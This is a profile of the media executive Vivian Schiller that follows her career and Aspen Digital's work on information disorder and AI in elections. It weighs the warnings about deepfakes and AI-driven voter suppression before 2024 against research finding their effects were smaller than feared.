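# Vivian Schiller on AI, elections and journalism

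## Schiller's career and the Commission on Information Disorder, to 2022

Vivian Schiller is an American media executive who works on how technology affects news and public information. From January 2020 until 2026 she led Aspen Digital, the programme on technology, media and cybersecurity at the Aspen Institute, a non-profit in Washington. She is now chief executive of the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, a philanthropy that funds work on AI. Her statements on AI are mostly about whether generative AI (systems that produce text, images, audio or video on request) endangers elections and how it affects journalism.

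Aspen Digital brings groups together and publishes the results of their meetings; it does not regulate or build AI. In the summer of 2026, it gathered publishers and technology companies in Silicon Valley for a day, with funding from the Siegel Family Endowment and the Packard Foundation as host. Participants could use what they heard, but needed a speaker's permission to name them. Aspen Digital's *Platforms, Publishers & the Future of News* (2026) followed in August. By Aspen Digital's account, the meeting produced a handful of "offers" of further work "rather than a single grand bargain". Aspen Digital cannot make a company keep an offer, so its influence depends on who attends and what they do afterward.

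People ask for Schiller's views largely because she has held senior jobs in both news and social media, running the digital operations of large news organisations and managing a social network's dealings with them. She is not an academic researcher, and she relies on other people's measurements of whether fakes change votes and how many readers newspapers lose to chatbots.

### From CNN to Aspen

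Schiller earned degrees in Russian at Cornell and Middlebury. She joined Turner Broadcasting in 1988 as a production assistant and rose to head CNN's documentary unit. In 2002 The New York Times and Discovery Communications hired her to build the Discovery Times Channel, their jointly owned television network. When the partnership ended in 2006, she moved to the newspaper full-time and later became general manager of NYTimes.com. She seated web developers among the journalists. The paper also opened its first Facebook pages and Twitter accounts in those years, when most publishers saw social networks as a cheap way to find readers. Much of what she has since said about platforms concerns the drawbacks of that arrangement.

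She ran NPR, the American public radio network, from 2009 to 2011. NPR expanded its digital output and set up its first investigative unit under her, but two controversies overshadowed her tenure. In October 2010 the network dismissed Juan Williams, a political analyst, after he said on Fox News that he grew nervous when he saw people in "Muslim garb" boarding a plane. Schiller said he was dismissed for a series of opinionated remarks that broke NPR's ethical rules for analysts. She added that Williams should have kept his feelings between himself and his psychiatrist or publicist, and apologised the same day. The board expressed confidence in her but withheld her bonus.

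The second controversy led to her resignation in March 2011. The activist James O'Keefe arranged for two men to pose as donors and secretly filmed their conversation with Ronald Schiller, an NPR fundraising executive, who described the Tea Party movement as racist. Vivian Schiller had announced his appointment in 2009, and Adweek's *Another Schiller Named NPR Brass, No Nepotism Involved* (2009) noted that the two are not related. Members of Congress were pressing to cut public broadcasting's budget when she resigned, and her departure was partly a way for NPR to show them that it could hold itself to account.

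At NBC News, where she became chief digital officer later that year, she oversaw NBC's purchase of Microsoft's share in their joint website and the site's absorption into the newsroom. She also closed EveryBlock, a site that gave residents news and data about their neighbourhoods. NBC switched it off in February 2013 without warning users or leaving them an archive, and its founder, Adrian Holovaty, accused her of spoiling any chance of a sale. Schiller said NBC had looked at ways to keep the site going and found none viable. She has since spent years arguing for the value of trustworthy news, but at NBC she decided that a local service did not fit the strategy.

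Schiller joined Twitter in January 2014 as head of news, took charge of its partnerships with journalists worldwide in July, and left in October amid a run of executive changes. She later became the first chief executive of the Civil Foundation, a non-profit attached to a journalism project built on blockchain, the shared-ledger technology behind cryptocurrencies. crypto.news' *Civil Foundation Appoints Inaugural CEO, Vivian Schiller* describes a planned marketplace for journalism without manipulative advertising or outside influence. In remarks reproduced in the Local News Initiative's *Vivian Schiller*, she praised the Texas Tribune for attending to growth and money from the start, and mocked the idea that "you declare yourself a not-for-profit and the money just pours in".

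The Aspen Institute (2019) announced Schiller's appointment that December. The new post put her in charge of three programmes: Communications and Society, Cybersecurity and Technology, and the Center for Urban Innovation. She said that much of her recent work had dealt with "the rise of technology and its impact on the information needs of citizens", and that she wanted to apply it to broader questions, including cybersecurity. The merged programme became Aspen Digital, so later biographies call her its founder. According to the Aspen Institute's *Vivian Schiller*, she also sits on the board of the Scott Trust, which owns The Guardian. She therefore has a publisher's interest in some of the disputes she comments on.

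Schiller left Aspen in the second half of 2026, so everything she said about the 2024 elections dates from her time there. Aspen Digital (2026) quoted her as executive director in a release of 6 April, and the programme's newsletter on the Silicon Valley meeting gave her the same title that summer. By 19 November Aspen Digital's *Our Team* no longer listed her and named Konstanze Frischen, a former journalist and vice president of the social-enterprise network Ashoka, as acting executive director. Within the following week the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation's *Our Team* listed Schiller as CEO, alongside Vilas Dhar, who remains president. The foundation, which had earlier helped to fund Aspen Digital's work on news, has an endowment of $1.5 billion (Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, *About President Vilas S. Dhar*).

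### The Commission on Information Disorder

Aspen Digital set up its Commission on Information Disorder in early 2021, soon after supporters of Donald Trump, many of them convinced that he had won the 2020 election, stormed the US Capitol. The term "information disorder" came from a 2017 report for the Council of Europe by Claire Wardle and Hossein Derakhshan, who proposed it because "fake news" had become a term of abuse. The commission used it to mean the spread of false or misleading information and the harm it does.

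The journalist Katie Couric co-chaired the commission with Chris Krebs, whom Trump had dismissed as head of the federal cybersecurity agency for vouching for the election, and Rashad Robinson, president of the civil rights group Color of Change. Other members included Prince Harry, the former Republican congressman Will Hurd, and the philanthropist Kathryn Murdoch. Alex Stamos, once Facebook's security chief, and Kate Starbird of the University of Washington had researched influence operations, coordinated and usually concealed campaigns to sway public opinion, often for a state. Craig Newmark Philanthropies, the Craigslist founder's charity, funded the work.

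Schiller headed the programme that ran the commission but was not one of its members, who were responsible for its conclusions. Ryan Merkley, a former chief of staff at the Wikimedia Foundation, directed the project from April 2021. The commission published its final report on 15 November. When Aspen Digital made Merkley its managing director three days later, Schiller credited him with leading the commission "on behalf of Aspen Digital" (Aspen Digital, 2021).

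The report treated information disorder as a crisis that makes other crises worse, since a public that cannot agree on facts struggles to deal with a pandemic or a disputed election. It partly blamed platforms that earn money from attention, and partly older problems such as distrust of institutions, inequality and the decline of local news. The commissioners wanted to reduce the worst harms of falsehood, above all for the people most exposed to them, and did not expect to eliminate it. They made fifteen recommendations.

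One group of recommendations concerned access to platform data. Platforms hold the records of who saw which post, and their terms of service generally forbid outsiders to collect data automatically. Researchers who do so anyway risk a lawsuit or a closed account. Three months before the report appeared, Facebook had shut out a New York University team that was studying political advertising. The commission asked Congress to protect researchers and journalists who gather public data responsibly in the public interest, and to require platforms to share some private data with qualified academics under privacy safeguards. It also wanted platforms to regularly publish the posts that reached very large audiences, along with the accounts behind them and the number of views. Outsiders could then check a company's claim that a false story had reached few people.

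Another proposal dealt with "superspreaders", the small number of accounts that spread a large share of misleading material. Platforms would write clear rules for these accounts, act faster and scale the penalty to the damage, regardless of the account holder's politics or public standing. The reasoning is that a false claim does more harm coming from an account with ten million followers than from one with fifty, although platforms had often given prominent users more latitude. However, somebody at the company must still decide that the claim is false, often while the facts are unsettled, and a faster penalty leaves less time to get that right.

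The commission's most far-reaching legal proposal would have changed Section 230, the 1996 law that protects American websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. Platforms would have lost that protection for content that someone pays to promote and for harm arising from their own design, including their recommendation systems. Ordinary posts would have stayed covered, but in those two cases a court could have considered the company's part in the harm.

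Losing an immunity, though, does not by itself create liability. A plaintiff must still show that the content or conduct broke some other law, and most false statements about politics are legal in the United States. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court held that platforms had not aided terrorism merely because Islamic State used their services and their software recommended its videos. The Court therefore did not need to decide, in the companion case against Google, whether Section 230 covered recommendations. The commission's change might well have exposed platforms to claims over fraudulent advertisements or defamation, but it would have done much less about lies concerning vaccines or vote counts, which were the kind that mainly concerned the commission.

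Joseph Bernstein had made a broader attack before the report was finished. His 2021 *Harper's Magazine* essay, *Bad News*, used the commission as an example of a new field that he named "Big Disinfo". He argued that the field had no working definition of disinformation and had shown little about how far it changes what people believe or do. He also thought the field's alarm suited the platforms, because a company that can supposedly talk voters into anything is attractive to advertisers. The final report partly addresses his criticism by presenting disinformation as a symptom of deeper social problems as well as a cause of harm. Bernstein was more convincing on the question of effects. The commission's strongest answer is its request for data, because neither side could measure what exposure to a false post does without the platforms' records.

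American law changed little after the commission's report. In December 2021 a bipartisan group of senators announced the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which would have given researchers legal protection and access to data, much as the commission had asked, but Congress had not passed it by the end of 2022. The commission had also called for a national strategy with clear responsibilities inside the federal government. The Department of Homeland Security announced a Disinformation Governance Board in April 2022 but dissolved it in August after an outcry over government policing of speech. The European Union's Digital Services Act, in force from November 2022, does require the largest platforms to open data to vetted researchers and keep public archives of advertisements. The Aspen report deserves little credit for that law, since the European Commission proposed it in December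 2020, before Aspen's commission began work. In the United States, platforms later reduced access to their data. Twitter ended free access in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers used to follow popular posts, in August 2024.

All fifteen recommendations date from a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the main ones concern how false material spreads and who profits from it. Making the material still took some labour in 2021. Generative AI reduced that labour and let people with no technical skill make deepfakes, which are synthetic or altered audio, images or video that show a real person saying or doing something they did not. It also strengthened a danger that the law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron had named the liar's dividend. Once people know that fakes are easy to make, a politician caught on a genuine recording can call it fake and hope that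 enough people believe the claim.

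## The warnings and the AI Elections Initiative, 2023–24

In 2023 Aspen Digital began preparing for the 2024 presidential election, the first in the United States since the release of ChatGPT. Schiller was still introducing the technology to general audiences that October, when she discussed it with Sigal Samuel, a senior reporter at Vox. Aspen's account of their conversation, *What Impact Will AI Really Have?* (2023), described AI as not especially new and not close to producing sentient robots. On 5 January 2024 the programme announced its AI Elections Initiative. Its staff had interviewed more than 60 people in technology companies, election offices, newsrooms, civic groups and universities, and concluded in *Launching the A.I. Elections Initiative* (2024) that these groups were not talking to one another enough.

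### Schiller's argument

Schiller gave her reasons on 1 February, when Aspen published Peabody's *Preparing for the AI Election Impact*, an interview with her and two colleagues, Josh Lawson and Tom Latkowski. She began by saying that trust in civic institutions, the political system and the traditional media was at a record low, and that polarisation made it hard for voters to discuss serious matters on the basis of facts. As evidence, she said that "just 4% of Americans today say they have faith in our system."

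Schiller's 4% figure almost certainly comes from Pew Research Center's *Americans' Dismal Views of the Nation's Politics* (2023). Pew asked how well the political system was working, not whether people had faith in it, and 4% said extremely or very well, while another 23% said somewhat well. Pew also found that 4% had a lot of confidence in the system's future, but a further third had some, and Schiller's wording leaves those people out. Her broader point stands, since 63% had little or no confidence and only 16% trusted the federal government to do the right thing most of the time, close to the lowest level in seventy years of polling. Still, a person can think the system works badly without having lost faith in it, so "just 4%" makes public opinion sound worse than Pew found.

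Schiller then turned to local news, which she said had collapsed over fifteen years while partisan national media grew. Researchers at Northwestern University had counted almost 2,900 American newspapers lost since 2005. This loss affects elections because counties and towns run them. National newsrooms will look into a suspicious recording of a presidential nominee within hours, but checking a rumour about a polling place in one school gymnasium takes a reporter who knows the county clerk, and many counties no longer have such a reporter.

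Lawson brought AI into the argument. Aspen Digital had hired him to lead the initiative after he served as chief state elections counsel in North Carolina and then ran work on electoral risk at Meta. He said that anyone could now make believable text, images, audio and video quickly and cheaply, in an information environment that was already poor. He hoped voters would eventually treat deepfakes like spam, as a nuisance rather than a cause for alarm, but expected that to take time.

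In a presidential race, Lawson expected journalists and campaign staff to expose a fake, so he worried more about the liar's dividend, which could leave confused voters to fall back on gut instinct. In a local race, there might be nobody to check the fake, and its victim might struggle to correct the record before the vote. This prediction depends on Schiller's point about local news, because a fake of a mayor differs much less from the presidential case if the town still has a working newspaper.

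Schiller and Lawson's argument is weakest on cost. Cheaper fakes do more harm only if expense had been holding liars back, and a flyer with the wrong election date was never expensive. Neither offered evidence in the interview that more fakes, or better ones, would change more votes. Their argument about tailoring was stronger, because writing a different message for every neighbourhood, in the language its residents speak, used to take a lot of people.

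When Aspen Digital's interviewer asked which countries were well prepared, Schiller pointed to Taiwan, where the January presidential election had been free and fair even though one report had found a 40% rise in disinformation beforehand. The 40% figure appears to come from an article by Moira Whelan for the Council on Foreign Relations, which Latkowski summarised in *Inaugural A.I. Elections Newsletter* (2024). It covers a year's growth in all disinformation, so it does not measure the effect of AI. Schiller added that in Slovakia, Argentina and elsewhere, people had either used AI to misrepresent candidates or used its existence as an excuse to dismiss embarrassing facts.

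Schiller described Aspen's role in the response as making sure that election officials, technology companies, the media and civic groups were "all talking to one another" and sharing solutions before November. Lawson pointed out that no single body sets election policy in the United States and no single company controls social media. A county clerk who discovers a false post may not know whom to call at the platform, and the platform's staff may not know which days of the count are most vulnerable to rumour. Meetings can fix that, but they can do little about low trust or closed newspapers, the problems Schiller had started with.

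### The council and its meetings

Aspen Digital listed eight funders for the initiative. They included the MacArthur, Packard and Skoll foundations, Stand Together (the philanthropic network that Charles Koch founded) and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, which Schiller now runs.

Alondra Nelson, Klon Kitchen and Kim Wyman chaired the advisory council. Nelson, a sociologist, had led the White House science office for part of 2022. Kitchen was a conservative analyst of national security and technology. Wyman, a Republican, had overseen Washington State's elections before working on election security for the federal government. The Aspen Institute named 33 other members. Some had taken part in the earlier commission or the debates around it, including Chris Krebs, Claire Wardle and Danielle Citron, who had helped to name the liar's dividend. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, TikTok and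 Hugging Face, which hosts openly available AI models, each had an employee on the council, but Meta and X did not.

Four of the eight funders were also represented, either in person or through an executive. The companies' presence was useful because their staff knew which safeguards were feasible and could take advice back to colleagues. It also meant that people from AI companies helped write the recommendations for their own industry.

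The first meeting took place in Miami in January, alongside a conference of the Knight Foundation, which funds journalism. About 100 people from civic groups, universities and foundations attended. Anya Schiffrin, who teaches technology and media at Columbia, later described the meeting as a wake-up call. She recalled hearing there that faked audio would be a real threat and that vote counting would be an especially risky time.

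In February the team spoke at the winter conference of the National Association of Secretaries of State, whose members are the chief election officials in most states. Latkowski reported that month that the audience was around 250, while Aspen Digital's review of the year reported over 250 election officials. The federal cybersecurity agency took part in the session, which included practical advice on reducing the risks from AI.

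Aspen and Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, planned a one-day, invitation-only meeting for April to bring technology companies and investors together with election officials and security experts. Later meetings included a roundtable of more than 30 leaders on voting access for marginalised communities, and a day of briefings for editors, reporters and columnists. In late October Aspen offered a webinar on five critical moments between election day and the inauguration.

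### Choosing three risks

Aspen Digital had listed nine risks when it launched the initiative. Some were about AI itself, such as convincing deepfakes, automated harassment of election officials and malware written with AI. Others were weaknesses in the defence. Platforms had cut the staff who moderate content, Congress was unlikely to legislate in time, and experts worked in isolation from one another. By June the advisory council had settled on three risks, and it published a checklist for each.

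Aspen traced the choice to the Miami meeting, where participants tried to separate what AI could really do in an election from the far-fetched possibilities then dominating public discussion. Latkowski described the chosen risks as the "most actionable", which is a sensible test for a checklist but does not rank the dangers by size. The liar's dividend was among the original nine but got no checklist of its own.

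Hyperlocal voter suppression targets particular communities with false messages about when, where or how to vote. Such a message can succeed by keeping some people at home, even if it persuades no one to change sides. The practice is much older than AI. According to Aspen Digital (2024), AI makes the lies more credible by adding personal details and the ability to hold a conversation, and it lowers the cost of text campaigns, interactive robocalls and fake local news sites.

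Influence operations across languages exploit automatic translation. Clumsy phrasing could once expose a propagandist who spoke no Vietnamese, but a language model can supply a native speaker's idioms and slang. In *Language-Based Influence Operations* (2024), the council asked platforms to offer election information and alerts in several languages, and to expect poorly funded groups to expand into languages they had not used before. It asked messaging services to watch open threads for attempts to target language minorities, and AI companies to consider safeguards for when their systems detected an unusually high number of translation requests. That signal is crude, because a county office translating a ballot guide would also produce it.

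The third risk was deepfakes of public figures. The council's examples in *Deepfaked Public Figures* (2024) included a celebrity's false endorsement of a minor candidate, a recording in which a secretary of state seems to plot to alter the vote totals, and a fake showing campaign officials bribing election workers. Several of these fakes would do more damage to confidence in the count than to any candidate, which fits Schiller's emphasis on trust.

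### A false message about a polling place

The council's *Hyperlocal Voter Suppression* (2024) includes the example of a text message claiming that "Voters are waiting six hours at Peace Elementary". Suppose it reaches several hundred people in one precinct on election morning, and there is no queue. The council sorted its advice by group, but most of the tasks clearly belong either before or after the message arrives.

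Election officials have the most to do beforehand. They publish polling places, hours and identification rules early, and they promote early voting because nobody can scare off a person who has already voted. They use a .gov web address, which private individuals cannot register, and include a .gov link in every text to help voters tell official messages from imitations. They also plan how to alert local news and community leaders, and make sure someone can update the website within minutes. They enlist people whom residents already trust, such as clergy, veterans and business owners.

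Newsrooms and civic groups warn voters that false messages may be very specific, seem personal, and arrive by text or phone. They also get to know the election office in advance so that reporters have someone to call on election day.

AI companies ban local voter suppression in their terms of use and watch for signs of it, such as a sudden demand for hundreds of variations on a message about polling places. Before releasing a new product, they consider how it might affect an election already under way. Messaging services adopt a similar ban and consider limiting how fast accounts can post, with tighter restrictions on new accounts.

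Social media platforms often use systems that look for posts likely to go viral, which can miss a lie aimed at a single precinct. If AI has also worded each copy differently, software that searches for identical text will miss most of them. The council therefore asked platforms to re-examine those systems, deliberately check content about sensitive districts, and open a dedicated channel for officials to report false claims. It also suggested using AI to recognise the same story in different words, the idea behind the headline of Nextgov's *Use AI to fight AI-generated election threats, report recommends* (2024).

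Then the text goes out. A recipient who has heard the warnings forwards it to the election office, or asks her pastor, who forwards it. Someone then has to find out whether the queue exists. The checklist omits this step, which is not trivial because six-hour waits do happen in American elections. Once the school confirms that voters are walking straight in, the office corrects the claim on its website, alerts local news and its community contacts, and reports any copies on social media. The platforms act on the reports and give official information more prominence. Reporters point people to the election office's notice. A chatbot asked about the polling place links the voter to the official source and advises checking there.

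The council's plan has no section for telephone companies, although their networks carry ordinary calls and texts, including the kind of text that begins the example. The Federal Communications Commission had partly addressed this gap in February, when it banned robocalls that use AI-generated voices after one imitated President Biden in New Hampshire. The checklist was also voluntary, and much of its advice to companies was to "review" or "consider" something. The correction works only if residents believe the county over the text. If Schiller was right about trust, the clergy and veterans may matter more than the website.

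### The Columbia forum and after

Aspen Digital and Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics held a public forum on AI and elections on 28 March 2024. Gillian Tett of the *Financial Times* asked Hillary Clinton, who chaired the institute's faculty advisory board, how alarmed she was about the coming elections. "Anybody who's not worried is not paying attention," Clinton replied, adding that people were already planning to interfere in elections around the world. She then described the Russian campaign against her in 2016 and called it primitive compared with what AI allowed.

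Aspen included the quotation in its write-up of 2 April 2024, *A.I. Election Threat is Significant*, and others then repeated it without naming the speaker. *AI's impact on elections is being overblown*, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, used it in September 2024 as an example of exaggerated early warnings. *Don't Panic Yet*, a paper from the Knight First Amendment Institute, credited it to "Aspen Digital, 2024". A reader could easily take it for Schiller's own view.

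Schiller's remarks that afternoon were more mixed. She opened the forum by arguing that a democracy should be judged partly by its capacity to absorb change, and that Americans had met disruptive technologies before and turned their ideas into reforms. She said that AI had tremendous potential for good and that she was confident the country could meet the challenge. But in the same speech, which Aspen Digital (2024) transcribed, she also said that people might stop believing anything they saw or heard, a prospect she called "more terrifying than anything else I can think of". Aspen's write-up included the passage about adapting but left out the one about terror, so it makes her sound calmer than she did in the speech.

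Yasmin Green, who ran Jigsaw, Google's unit for threats to open societies, offered a useful correction to that fear on the panel Schiller moderated. The Institute of Global Politics' *IGP and Aspen Digital Summit Addresses Threat of AI on Global Elections* (2024) quotes her as saying that trust had "migrated" from institutions to other people rather than evaporated. Jigsaw's research with young users had found that they often read the comments before the article to see whether others thought it was fake. On this account, people still believe things but take their cues from strangers, some of whom may be chatbots posing as human.

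Clint Watts, head of Microsoft's threat analysis centre, told the panel that a deepfake of a presidential candidate would probably not change the world. He said that crowds quickly spot a fake video in public, and that he was more concerned about audio and about people who receive something alone and in private. Schiller agreed that a spectacular presidential deepfake was unlikely to have a huge impact. She was more worried about material on messaging platforms, where outsiders cannot see it, and she pressed David Agranovich of Meta on what the company was doing about WhatsApp.

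Agranovich proposed keeping the encryption, giving users ways to report bad content, and having AI companies embed watermarks that a messaging app could detect without anyone reading the message. But a propagandist can choose a tool that adds no watermark. Schiller replied that Meta could stop bad content going viral while still protecting encryption. Her position by the end of March was therefore close to Lawson's. She was less concerned about famous fakes than about fakes that never reach anyone who could correct them.

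At the Aspen Ideas Festival that summer, Schiller moderated a session on how to prepare voters for convincing fakes. She drew on the experience of three people. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, had led the effort to protect the January election that Schiller had praised in February. Jocelyn Benson, Michigan's secretary of state, had been through the previous two American election cycles, and Ginny Badanes ran Microsoft's programme on threats to democracy and sat on Aspen's council. The discussion, released in September as Aspen Ideas' *The First AI Elections* (2024), centred on "inoculating" voters, or warning them about a deception before they meet it. This method can turn healthy scepticism into a general distrust of facts, a risk Lawson had raised in February and the outcome Schiller feared most.

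On 21 October, two weeks before the vote, Schiller joined a panel organised by New York University and the Brennan Center for Justice, titled *Has the AI Election Threat Materialized?* The organisers had seen no flood of deepfakes so far, and wondered whether the warnings had prevented one.

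## What happened in 2024, and how the warnings held up

After the vote, Schiller and Latkowski reviewed the year in a post for Aspen Digital. They wrote that the worst cases "did not come to pass – at least, not at scale", and that AI's effect had been uneven and much subtler than people had expected. But they thought it "isn't entirely true" that AI was the dog that didn't bark, as some commentators were already saying, because people in several countries had used it to mislead voters. Schiller and Latkowski expected AI's influence on elections to grow. They disclosed that they had used generative AI to help edit the post and come up with a headline.

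Their objection depends on a handful of examples. One of them, an AI-generated picture of the Bangladeshi opposition politician Rumeen Farhana in a bikini, was sexual harassment whether or not it lost her any votes. The others involve deceiving the public, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

### The robocall, the recording and the bots

Two days before New Hampshire's primary in January 2024, Democrats received phone calls that imitated President Biden's voice. The voice told them to save their votes for November, saying that voting that Tuesday would only help the Republicans. According to FIRE, an American free-speech organisation, the call falsely suggested that anyone who voted in the primary would be ineligible to vote in the general election. The state attorney general's office estimated that between 5,000 and 25,000 calls went out.

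Steve Kramer, a political consultant who had worked for Biden's rival Dean Phillips, had paid a magician $150 to make the recording. The Federal Communications Commission fined Kramer $6 million, and Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, agreed to pay $1 million. In June 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of all 22 criminal charges of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. Biden, whose name was not on the ballot, won the primary easily on write-in votes. The call was an attempt at voter suppression, but nobody has shown that it kept a measurable number of people from voting.

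Schiller and Latkowski's boldest claim was that a fake recording of a candidate in Slovakia went viral, "costing him the election". The recording appeared two days before the parliamentary vote of September 2023, when campaigning was legally banned. In it, voices resembling those of Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, and the journalist Monika Tódová discussed rigging the result, partly by buying votes from the Roma minority. Šimečka and Tódová both said it was fake. Robert Fico's party, Smer, won with 23% of the vote to Progressive Slovakia's 18%, although some late polls had put Progressive Slovakia level or ahead.

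The main evidence that the recording mattered is the gap between the polls and the result, but this evidence is weak. Exit polls, which ask people how they have just voted, also put Progressive Slovakia ahead. If the recording had changed many minds, the exit polls should have picked that up, so the pollsters had probably been overestimating the party all along. Lluis de Nadal and Peter Jančárik, who examined the case in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* in 2024, also disputed the popular story that a deepfake had swung the election. The recording may have lost Šimečka some votes, but nobody has shown that it lost him nearly five points.

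The review's other main example is Meliorator, software that people at the Russian state broadcaster RT used to create fake personas on X and run them in bulk. American, Canadian and Dutch agencies exposed it in July 2024, and the US Justice Department identified 968 accounts. Schiller and Latkowski wrote that the operation used AI "to significant effect", and noted that some accounts had over 100,000 followers. A follower count measures a potential audience at most, and it can include other bots. The agencies explained how the software worked but did not measure whether it changed anyone's opinion, so "significant effect" goes further than the evidence.

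### Counting the fakes

Schiller and Latkowski also drew three lessons from other people's research: half of deepfakes were not deceptive, deception can thrive without AI, and demand drives misinformation more than supply does. All three match the findings of the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, by the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan.

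Kapoor and Narayanan reviewed all 78 cases in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in elections around the world in 2024. They first judged whether somebody had meant to deceive. They counted a fake of a candidate saying something he had never said as deceptive, but not parody, openly translated speeches or chatbot errors. They found no deceptive intent in 39 cases. In California, for example, a candidate with laryngitis used a clone of his own voice to talk to voters, and Venezuelan journalists presented the news through AI avatars to avoid government reprisals.

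They estimated that the material in each of the 39 deceptive cases could have been made without AI for no more than a few hundred dollars, by hiring an actor, a video editor or someone skilled in Photoshop. The Biden robocall was a fixed recording, so a human impersonator could have made it about as easily. They also cited counts of "cheap fakes", which are misleading edits or mislabelled clips made with ordinary tools. These outnumbered AI fakes by seven to one in the News Literacy Project's collection of misinformation about the 2024 American election, and by more than twenty to one in Bangladesh.

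Kapoor and Narayanan attributed these numbers to demand. People look for material that fits what they already believe, and they examine it less closely. A crude clip is good enough for that audience, and a polished one will rarely persuade people on the other side. Additional clips therefore mostly compete for the attention of the same partisans.

The study has limits, several of which Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged. Seventy-eight cases is a small number for a year of elections worldwide, and a German Marshall Fund list covering a slightly longer period had 133. Postiglione, Gortner and colleagues (2026), in *A Nonpartisan Study of Deepfake Activity and Engagement*, later collected 231 confirmed deepfakes from the American campaign and its aftermath alone, with activity rising before key election events. WIRED's database evidently missed a lot, and it counts a fake that millions saw the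 same as one that hardly anyone saw. The half of cases classed as "not deceptive" can also include harmful ones, such as a chatbot giving a voter the wrong date.

The cost estimates also cover only single items. Hiring people to write the hundreds of local versions that worried Aspen would cost far more than one Photoshop job.

*Generative Propaganda* (2025) offers a different reason why so much of the AI material was openly AI-made. In it, influencers and political consultants say they made their use of AI obvious, or used it to promote their own side, to limit legal and reputational risks. If that is right, the pattern of 2024 was partly due to caution, and it could change if creators stop expecting a penalty.

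Schiller and Latkowski wrote that addressing people's desire for misinformation would do far more than concentrating on AI's role in producing it, but they did not apply this idea consistently. They expected AI's influence to grow because fakes would become cheaper, more sophisticated and harder to detect, which is an argument about supply, not demand. Most of Aspen's checklists also dealt with producing, spotting and correcting false messages.

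### The case against alarm

Felix Simon, who has also written about AI and news for Aspen Digital, and Sacha Altay made the broadest case against the warnings in *Don't Panic Yet*, the July 2025 paper that cited Aspen's page with the Clinton quotation as an example of alarm. They broke the fear of a flood of AI falsehoods into premises that must all be true for the flood to change an election.

The first premise is that generative AI helps liars more than it helps honest people. Simon and Altay doubted that anyone could measure this but granted it for the sake of argument.

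Next, the material has to reach people and hold their attention. Simon and Altay regarded this as the main obstacle, because AI makes a message cheaper to write without making people any more likely to see it. During a campaign, voters already get more messages than they can absorb, and most get their news from a few familiar sources. Simon and Altay conceded that AI content could have more effect where little other information circulates. Schiller had made much the same point about counties without a newspaper, so the two sides are closer on this question than the paper's treatment of Aspen suggests.

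Finally, the material has to persuade, and here they relied on decades of research into campaigns. In an analysis of 40 field experiments, the estimated average effect of campaign contact and advertising on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections was zero. In another experiment, about 1.7 million persuadable voters were shown an average of 754 advertisements each over eight months, with minimal effects. If professional campaigns with large budgets change so few votes, a stranger's fake video is unlikely to change many.

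Simon and Altay also gave reasons to doubt that better or more personalised fakes would have more influence. They argued that a video's source matters more than its quality, so a shaky phone video shared by the BBC will influence more people than a flawless one from an unknown account. They cited experiments in which messages that GPT-4 tailored to individuals persuaded people no better than its generic ones. To personalise messages, a campaign would also need accurate data about each voter and a way to deliver each one.

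This argument is strong when applied to votes for candidates but weaker when applied to voter suppression, which can work without changing anyone's choice of candidate. It also does little to address Schiller's main fear, which was the loss of trust. Simon and Altay treated the "destabilization of reality" as a separate concern, and experiments on advertising and vote choice cannot settle it.

### Did preparation prevent the harm?

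Schiller and Latkowski had another explanation for the quiet year, writing that collaboration and early intervention had played "a critical role" in raising awareness and reducing some of the harm. They pointed to the accord that twenty technology companies signed at the Munich Security Conference in February 2024, "with the encouragement of Aspen and others". The signatories included OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and X.

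The Munich accord covered realistic fakes of candidates and election officials, and false information about when, where and how to vote. The companies promised to develop ways to mark and trace AI content, look for deceptive material on their services, respond to it and share what they learned. They did not promise to ban deceptive material, and the accord had no penalties or outside auditor.

There is some evidence that safeguards prevented some misuse. OpenAI said that ChatGPT had refused more than 250,000 requests for images of the American candidates in the month before the vote. But nobody knows how many of the people making those requests wanted a joke picture, or how many went to another tool. X's image generator, Grok, had been making pictures of Trump and Harris with few restrictions since August.

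The election could have been quiet because the threat was always small, or because the threat was large and the preparation worked. The result counts only against the claim that the threat was large and the defences failed. To tell the first two explanations apart, researchers would need to compare places or periods with different levels of preparation, or find out what happened to the attempts that safeguards blocked.

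Kapoor and Narayanan's cost estimates support the sceptics on one point. If a liar could have made almost any of these fakes without AI for a few hundred dollars, restrictions on AI tools were probably not what held him back. That reasoning does not apply to election officials' work, because an early warning or a quick correction works equally well against an actor's voice and a cloned one. Aspen's meetings with secretaries of state are therefore more likely than the Munich accord to have prevented harm, though Schiller and Latkowski did not identify an attack that either one stopped.

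"Quiet" describes only what people could see. Databases of deepfakes depend heavily on cases that reporters and researchers notice, so all of them could easily miss the private messages that most worried Schiller.

### The elections of 2025 and chatbots that argue

There were many attempts to deceive voters in the 2025 elections, but no clear sign that AI decided a result. Before Germany voted in February, videos appeared to show postal ballots that left out the far-right party AfD, and other ballots being shredded. Officials said the videos were fake, and the security agencies suspected a Russian operation. The makers seem to have used printed ballots and a camera, which fits the argument about cheap fakes. The AfD won about 21% of the vote, close to what the final polls showed.

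In Canada, researchers at the Media Ecosystem Observatory found Facebook advertisements that imitated news reports and used deepfakes of the prime minister, Mark Carney. Most promoted fraudulent investments. In Australia, reporters at the public broadcaster ABC investigated Pravda Australia, a pro-Russian site with few readers that seemed intended to get its articles into chatbots' answers.

Experiments with chatbots also provided the best new support for the warnings. Hause Lin and colleagues reported experiments in *Nature* in December 2025 in which people talked to a chatbot that argued for a particular candidate. About 2,300 Americans took part before the 2024 election and rated the candidates on a 100-point scale. A chatbot arguing for Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, and one arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. The 3.9-point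 shift was roughly four times the effect earlier studies had found for video advertisements. In similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, voters who opposed the chatbot's candidate moved about ten points towards that candidate.

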